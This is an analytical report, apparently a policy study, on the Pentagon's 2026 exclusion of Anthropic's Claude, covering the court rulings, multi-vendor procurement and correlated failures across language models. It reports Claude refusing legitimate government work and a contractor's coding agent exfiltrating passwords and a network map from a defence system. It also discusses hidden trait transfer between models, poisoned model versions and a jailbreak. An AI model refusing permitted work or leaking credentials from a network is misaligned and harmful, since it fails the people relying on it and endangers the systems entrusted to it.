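While the Pentagon was removing Claude, parts of the security establishment appear to have adopted another line of Anthropic models, Claude Mythos, which is particularly good at finding weaknesses in software. In June the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use Mythos for cyber attacks. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* quotes the newspaper as saying that Anthropic had placed "about half a dozen staff" at the agency to guide its use and customise models.

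Other evidence also suggests that some security staff used Mythos while the Pentagon was officially leaving Anthropic. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Claude tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. In August the judge in California wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" which the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). The reports of actual use are second-hand or anonymous, but together with the official statements they make such use likely.

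Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a defence contractor, said that one analyst used Anthropic's Mythos to review eight live systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. The participants supplied these figures themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many have been fixed. By the start of December, Anthropic had opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector cyber teams on Amazon's government cloud.

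Civilian agencies openly resumed using Claude. In April, after mixed early court rulings, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could keep working with agencies outside the Pentagon while the lawsuits continued. The Federal Communications Commission, which had cancelled a trial of Claude on 11 March, restarted it in July under a $1 order.

On 27 October the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a 40 per cent discount on Anthropic's usage-based prices, shortly before the company's earlier $1 offer was due to expire. Business Today reports Anthropic's claims that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified those numbers. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's government business outside the Pentagon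 grew quickly while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk.

Claude may also have entered a defence network without permission. WIRED reported on 29 October that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system holds controlled unclassified information. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

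Accenture denies the allegations and said that an independent investigation had found them "to be without merit", but when WIRED pressed, the company did not say who had investigated (The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026)). The Pentagon would not comment. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* treats the leak of login details as confirmed, which goes further than the other accounts. WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system.

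WIRED dated the incident only to "earlier this year", so it may have begun before the ban. If the report is accurate, it shows that even after commanders remove the software they know about, an employee with a personal subscription and a password can bring the same model back. The report is weak evidence about Claude's alignment, because the contractor reportedly gave the agent the credentials and the agent needed an internet connection to do its work. The outside website also had a known flaw that let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent, although there is no public evidence that anyone did.

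None of this changed the Pentagon's formal position. In August the California court struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the other, which rests on a different statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Michael said in October that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

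On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, CNBC asked Michael whether he still considered the company a supply-chain risk. "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," he said. He complained that its terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions go beyond the two limits that ended the talks in February, and he may have been describing Anthropic's standard terms.

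CNBC also asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that the Pentagon did not use Claude for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer is narrower than the October statement that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It does not rule out uses that Anthropic permits, which could include finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own software.

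### Whether alignment was a reason

Michael came closest to an argument about alignment on 12 March. He told CNBC that Anthropic had a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution", the written principles that the company trains Claude to follow. He said this preference could "pollute the supply chain" and leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour (Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*).

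The worry that Claude would refuse legitimate work had some basis. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) mentions more than one occasion when restrictions trained into Claude stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

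Michael feared that Claude would do what its developer had openly trained it to do when its customer wanted something else. This differs from hidden misalignment, in which a model has goals that neither its developer nor its customer intended. Before the dispute, defence officials had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. They had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March.

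The government used the difficulty of inspecting AI models as part of its legal argument. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). Two appeals judges had suggested in May that the unpredictability of AI, combined with distrust of the vendor, could justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On this view, the Pentagon had to trust Anthropic because it couldn't check the model itself, and it no longer did.

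The opacity of models can't explain why the Pentagon removed Claude in particular. The judge in California recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon replaced it with models whose alignment was equally unverified, from companies that had not made the same objections. It would also have kept Claude if Anthropic had accepted the contract term, even though signing would not have changed how Claude behaves. Even after the break, the Pentagon kept pursuing an agreement and told the company that "we are very close here".

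It was Anthropic that cited the unpredictability of AI, as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Hegseth called the concern understandable but would not let a vendor have a veto. This is some evidence that a developer's warning about its own model will carry little weight if it comes as a condition of sale. The Pentagon might respond differently to a warning that left the decision to its own officials.

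Michael does claim that the government has acted fast over a problem with a model itself. In his account, the government discovered that a model was jailbroken, meaning someone had got past its safeguards, Anthropic refused to pull it back, and the company was under export controls within two hours. But export controls limit who else can have a technology and don't require the government to stop using it.

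The Pentagon has therefore shown that it can remove a model it relies on, even during a war, when its leaders want it gone and rival products are available. Davies's exemption suggests that removal depends heavily on those rivals. In March, an office that wanted to keep Claude had to show that no viable alternative existed, which became harder as other companies' models gained approval. If the Pentagon withdrew every frontier model over unverified alignment, any mission-critical task that people could no longer do without one would meet the same standard for an exemption.

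## Can an agency that buys from several developers drop any one of them?

In 2026 the Pentagon arranged to run models from several developers on its classified networks, where it had relied on Claude. With approved alternatives, it can more easily drop a model that turns out to be faulty. The alternatives help much less if the Pentagon wants to drop a model because its alignment is unverified, since their alignment is unverified too.

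### The new suppliers

The Pentagon hired four developers in 2025, but its technology chief, Emil Michael, later told investors that it signed those contracts "without a lot of specificity", according to Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that only Anthropic's models became part of classified work, through Palantir.

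The Pentagon arranged replacements for Claude while it was still in a dispute with Anthropic. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a 23 February deal to use Grok on classified systems and a 28 February deal with OpenAI, made the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers Secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs.

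The Pentagon gained fewer than eight separate frontier models from this. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are the established frontier developers on the list. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet publicly released any model.

It is also unclear when the new models were ready to use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that all eight companies had approval for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson said some were still finalising their contracts. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies were fully authorised.

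The dates are clearer for unclassified networks. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the portal that 1.7 million staff have used, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had announced in February that ChatGPT would be added, and Defense One reported that "months of security testing" came before the launch.

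In September, Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake because it might fall behind its competitors, Vincent reported. In May, he had given a different reason, that a sole partner might not want to work on the Pentagon's terms. Buying from several developers is a sensible response to both problems, but neither has much to do with alignment.

### What makes models interchangeable

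An agency can replace a model quickly if its software can send the same requests to another model that is already approved for the same network. The network also needs enough spare computing power for the extra work, and staff need to have tested the replacement on the tasks it will take over. The Pentagon meets some of these conditions.

GenAI.mil offers three products behind one login, so someone who loses access to Grok can open Gemini. Other software can't switch models as easily without a common interface, which lets a program send requests to several models in the same format. An official complained in September that GenAI.mil offered programs no interface at all. The department says it is building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", but Palantir reportedly had to rebuild parts of Maven when it replaced Claude.

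The Pentagon has done better on parallel accreditation, at least for unclassified work, where all three products are approved to handle sensitive data. Andrew Mapes, a Pentagon AI official, said in May that the department also wanted more models on GenAI.mil at both classified levels (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

Getting commercial AI approved for classified networks still seems to be a problem. On 27 October Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud companies get onto them, including whether several military departments and intelligence organisations could share one authorisation. The advisory board has up to 12 months to finish the study, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

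The board will also examine computing infrastructure. A commercial cloud company can often move extra work to another data centre, but a classified network has only the machines installed and cleared for it. If one developer leaves, the others need enough computing capacity on that network to take over its work. The May announcement promised that the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products but gave no capacity figures.

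An agency's testing is harder for outsiders to assess. Security tests check whether a product protects data, not whether it can take over a particular job. To find that out, an agency would keep a set of its own tasks with known answers and rerun it on every model and new version. Warren asked Hegseth in July what internal testing the department does to compare the accuracy of different providers' models. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, told DefenseScoop that users with several models can compare the answers themselves. Such comparisons are useful, but they expose an error only when the models disagree.

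Models also differ in what they do well. Federal News Network reported that military users were slow to give up Claude, which much of the government considered better than its competitors. Michael now says the replacements have different strengths depending on the mission. An office that chooses the best model for each task will find that model harder to replace.

### A flaw in one model and a doubt about all of them

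Suppose Grok starts misreading map references after an update. An agency that also has ChatGPT and Gemini can move the work to them until xAI fixes the problem. Moving the work would not resolve a concern that Grok's alignment is unverified, because the same doubt applies equally to ChatGPT and Gemini.

An agency might still hope that at least one of its models is sound. That hope is less reasonable if the models' flaws have the same causes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a flaw.

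Suppose each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose half of each model's risk comes from something they share, such as training data. There is a 5 per cent chance that the shared cause makes all three flawed, and a 0.05³ chance that each has a separate flaw of its own. The chance that all three are flawed is then about 0.05 + 0.05³, or 5 per cent, which is fifty times higher.

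| Part of each model's risk that is shared | Chance that all three are flawed | Chance that a second model is flawed if the first is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 10% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 18% |
| Half | 5% | 53% |
| All | 10% | 100% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance of a serious flaw or how much of that risk the models share. But even a small shared risk removes most of the protection: sharing a tenth of the risk makes a triple failure about ten times as likely. The last column matters most to an agency that has found a flaw in one model and wants to switch. If half the risk is shared, the replacement is slightly more likely than not to be flawed too.

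An agency that divides its work among several models is also more likely to have a flawed one, though that model will handle less of the work than a sole model would. If each of the three models independently has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, which gives some idea of how much they share. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33 per cent. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent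 for random picks.

Models from the same company erred together more often, so buying from different companies has some benefit. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they had different developers and designs, so an agency that buys only the best models benefits less from using several developers. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that as AI improves, errors unique to one model disappear faster than shared ones. If so, better models would have a lower total risk, but a larger proportion of it would be shared.

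Models may sometimes agree on a wrong answer just because it is tempting, as in a trick question. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns each pair of models shared. They then checked how often the same pairs failed together on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

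The pairs of models that differed most in their writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where zero is chance). An agency could therefore reduce the risk of its models failing together by choosing suppliers whose models measurably differ, rather than just buying from different companies. But the overall link between differences in writing and shared errors was weak, and even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict.

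An agency could also give the same task to several models and accept the majority's answer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the reliability improvement expected if failures were independent, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all three. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often failed to pick the right answer.

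Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself. Two forecasters who put every event near 50 per cent would always err in the same direction, because the outcome is the same for both. The models are also old. Still, all three overestimated how often events would happen, and an analyst could easily mistake agreement caused by this shared bias for independent agreement.

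Spiro suggests that the companies' models make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback and have similar designs. Researchers have also found that a model trained on text that another model wrote sometimes picks up the other model's traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a liking for cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to cats.

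Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect with ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference could rise even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a developer would not find the problem by reading its training data.

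The effect's importance is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of extra training that uses less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may be rare in the main training of frontier models. A fondness for cats is also very different from a hidden plan to mislead an intelligence agency, and the studies of shared errors measure wrong answers, not goals. They are good evidence against treating models from different companies as independent, but an agency can't use them to determine which row of the table it is in.

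### Choosing the developer with the best safety evidence

Competition could still help if agencies favoured the developer with the best evidence of safety. No developer can prove that its model is aligned, but some test more thoroughly than others, publish more of the results or give outsiders more access. Developers would then have a commercial reason to improve their evidence, especially if the customer was large, and the agency could give its riskiest work to the model with the strongest evidence.

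The Pentagon's published buying criteria emphasize other qualities. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes "model objectivity" a primary standard for procurement but does not define it, according to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary. Hegseth wanted to exclude models with what he called ideological "tuning". Mark Dalton, a policy director quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, agreed that military AI needs accurate outputs but asked what objectivity would mean in judging an adversary's intentions.

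The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires truthfulness and neutrality terms in new federal contracts for language models. The Pentagon issued templates for these terms on 20 October 2026, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

The White House rules may give buyers some safety evidence as a by-product. Agencies must ask the vendor for information such as a model or system card, a document in which developers often describe their safety tests. Asking about evaluations of the model is optional, according to Executive Gov. A model that deliberately left out important intelligence would presumably break the truthfulness term, but the agency could enforce that term only after discovering the omission.

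None of these published terms gives a developer credit for better evidence of alignment. The eight classified agreements might, but the Pentagon had not released their terms when Warren asked for them in July. She also asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to choose Reflection. Reflection had not released a model, so it can't have had much public safety evidence to offer.

So far the Pentagon seems to have used competition mainly to get its own terms. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". Even a contract that rewarded safety evidence could backfire if officials counted reported problems against a developer. A developer that looked hard for bad behaviour and published what it found could then lose to one that had barely looked.

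The case for several suppliers would be much stronger if one developer found a way to verify its model's alignment. An agency that already had that model approved and running on its networks could move work to it quickly. If Anthropic were the first to do this, the Pentagon would have to readmit a supplier it has excluded.

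## What can a government legally do to keep or end access to a model?

An American agency has at least six ways to stop using a model, but fewer ways to make an unwilling developer supply one. The mildest ways to stop require no evidence that anything is wrong with the model. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used both exclusion statutes in the table and threatened to use a third law to force the company to supply its model.

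| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let an option lapse | Contracting officer | None | Almost none |
| Terminate for convenience | Contracting officer | Ending the contract is in the government's interest | Contract appeals board or Court of Federal Claims, mostly over money |
| Revoke an authority to operate | The official responsible for approving the system | The risk is unacceptable | Internal |
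| Directive to civilian agencies | President | None in the 2026 case | Lawsuit against the agencies that carry it out |
| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Secretary of Defense | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and nothing milder will do | Federal district court |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of the agency | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and nothing milder will do | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

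### Ending a contract or an approval

Many federal contracts run for a fixed period and give the government an option to extend them. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contracting officer must justify an extension but can let the option lapse without giving a reason. The supplier has little basis to object, since the government never promised to extend the contract. But an agency that suddenly becomes worried about a model may have to wait months for the contract to expire.

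Termination for convenience is quicker, because a standard clause lets the government end a contract early whenever that is in its interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government then pays for completed work and some of the costs of stopping. The supplier can dispute the amount, but to overturn the decision it generally has to show bad faith or something close to it. The prototype agreements of 2025 fall outside many procurement rules, so the Pentagon's right to leave one early depends on its terms.

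The official responsible for a system's authority to operate can revoke that authority if the risk becomes unacceptable, and the vendor has no regular route of appeal. This power suits cases where a model's alignment hasn't been verified, because the official can act on the risk without accusing anyone. An agency can also decline to approve the next version of a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

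The Pentagon could have dropped Anthropic through these ordinary channels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help it move to another provider, and Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI vendor. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary powers wouldn't cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, as when a company such as Palantir builds Claude into its own product. Lin answered that the Pentagon hadn't given this reason at the time, and she cited a rule that restricts subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred.

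Her answer is only partly convincing because the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial items, and a developer might argue that its model qualifies. But the Pentagon can also instruct its contractors directly. The Justice Department acknowledged in court that the Pentagon could tell them not to use Claude even as a tool for writing software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

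The Constitution bars the government from ending a contract to punish a supplier for its speech, even through a routine termination. At a hearing in the California case, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would break this rule. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already settled that question.

### The directive to civilian agencies

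On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology. The post cited no statute and made no finding about the model. Agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders. On 2 March the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that nobody there had checked what relied on Claude before the order came.

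Lin ruled that Trump's directive was retaliation and that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying it out. Anthropic had also argued that Trump lacked the power to issue the directive, but she found that the company hadn't shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A directive would probably be easier to defend in court if the president gave a safety reason and applied it evenly to every developer.

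### The two exclusion statutes

Congress wrote § 3252 in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The Secretary can do this only if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it.

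The Secretary must first consult procurement officials. He must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

The designation was narrower than its name suggests. The Justice Department told the court that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system unless the Pentagon separately forbade it. If officials had feared that Claude was misaligned, this would have been a serious gap, because a model writing software could hide a weakness in the code.

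The other statute, § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, its definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, integrity or operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found an urgent national-security interest, which allowed him to act before Anthropic could respond.

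An excluded company can seek review only in the D.C. Circuit (the federal appeals court in Washington) and only within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The Yale Journal on Regulation calls the statute "rarely used".

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic in March, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin struck down the § 3252 designation, Trump's directive as the agencies had applied it, and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order.

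Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic's limits on Claude's use had been in place for two years, but officials did not mention a supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public. In his risk memo, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

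She also found that the designation didn't fit the statute. She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and did not consider a company that openly insists on contract terms to be an adversary planning sabotage. She also found the procedure faulty. Michael wrote his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence rather than Michael, who was Anthropic's opponent in the contract talks. The six identical letters to congressional committees included no discussion of less intrusive measures.

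Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the designation. A reply could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government didn't contest this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

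Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the case as of 12 October.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

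In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the case record, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Neomi Rao joining Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion.

The majority's argument starts with the word "manipulate". Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Katsas held that this counts as manipulating a product's design and operation. The definition hinges "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in an Associated Press story carried by myMotherLode. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

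They then asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Military Times quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

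By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The California record weakens that reasoning, because it shows that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

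On the constitutional claims, the majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision, and that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The ruling leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it shouldn't apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

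The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because only § 3252 requires an adversary, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's threat of 24 February supports the majority's view, because he tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin's view is better supported on the wider measures, since barring contractors from all business with Anthropic would have done little to protect a military network.

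On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. The company also argues that the Pentagon bypassed the statute's notice-and-response protections, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due-process decisions, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority had excused the procedural shortfalls as harmless on the grounds that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

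Seventeen former national-security officials supported the petition and warned that developers would avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

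Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't by itself explain why the Pentagon needed a power designed to counter sabotage.

On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is the latest step on the public record, and the designation remains in force.

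### The argument from opacity

The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it would evaluate hardware. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas called Claude unpredictable and Rao called it a black box, Bloomberg Government reported. Katsas also said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" in three months.

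If the Pentagon can't fully inspect a model, a developer could hide an unwanted function in a new version, and testing might miss it. The Pentagon then has to rely on the developer's good faith, and it no longer trusts Anthropic.

The government said it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Only this loss of trust was specific to Anthropic, since the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than its rivals.

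This is partly reasonable, since a customer who can't inspect a product has more reason to care who made it, and a government doesn't need proof of sabotage to prefer a friendlier supplier. But the evidence of bad faith was thin. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had interfered with operations or planned to. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the designation. Officials can't have been very worried about a secretly poisoned model if a signed contract could have restored their trust.

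Anthropic offered evidence that the Pentagon tests each model on realistic tasks before installing it, and the government offered no evidence that such tests would miss a planted vulnerability. The court therefore treated the point as undisputed, which reflects how the parties argued the case and doesn't establish that the tests work. A government that withdrew a model over unverified alignment would have to argue, as the government did not here, that its own testing is inadequate. It would then be admitting that its tests can't verify the alignment of the models it keeps, either.

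Trusting the supplier also addresses only part of the risk, because even an honest developer can produce a misaligned model without knowing it. Lin's order lists as undisputed that language models, including Claude, can give responses that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk is greater when they act with little supervision.

### Compelling a developer to supply a model

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get Claude without its restrictions. The Act's best-known power lets the President require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed what he wanted.

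An order to deliver an existing model is relatively close to the Act's usual purpose, because the developer already sells the model and can deliver it by copying files to an approved network. But Commerce Department rules generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were among those terms.

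An order to retrain a model would require the developer to make something that doesn't exist yet. Engineers would have to choose new training material, adjust the model until it stopped refusing certain requests, and test the result. The same rules let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. The developer might also argue that the order forces it to speak, because training a model involves deciding what it will say. Lin protected Anthropic's public statements about Claude but didn't decide whether training is also speech.

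The two rulings suggest different answers to what the Pentagon would have had to order. The California record describes the disputed limits as purely contractual, so an order to supply the existing Claude Gov without those terms would have been enough. The D.C. Circuit emphasised restrictions trained into the model, which only retraining could remove. The Pentagon would also have trouble trusting a model retrained under compulsion, because the new model would be opaque and it would be hard to check that the coerced developer's engineers had done the work properly.

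Contract terms are a less drastic way to secure supply. Besides the "all lawful purposes" clause, a contract can require the developer to give notice before retiring a model or to help during a transition. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had a coherent published strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems but undermined it with threats and punitive measures. Hegseth's post of 27 February, for example, said Anthropic would keep providing services for up to six months, and Trump's post threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help. Neither post cited a law that required Anthropic to do so.

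An agency with an installed copy of a model has some protection even without such powers, because Anthropic can't access the copy and a dispute with the company wouldn't stop it from running. The agency might lose its legal right to use the copy, and it would lose support and new versions. If Katsas is right about the pace of change, the copy would soon fall well behind newer models.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

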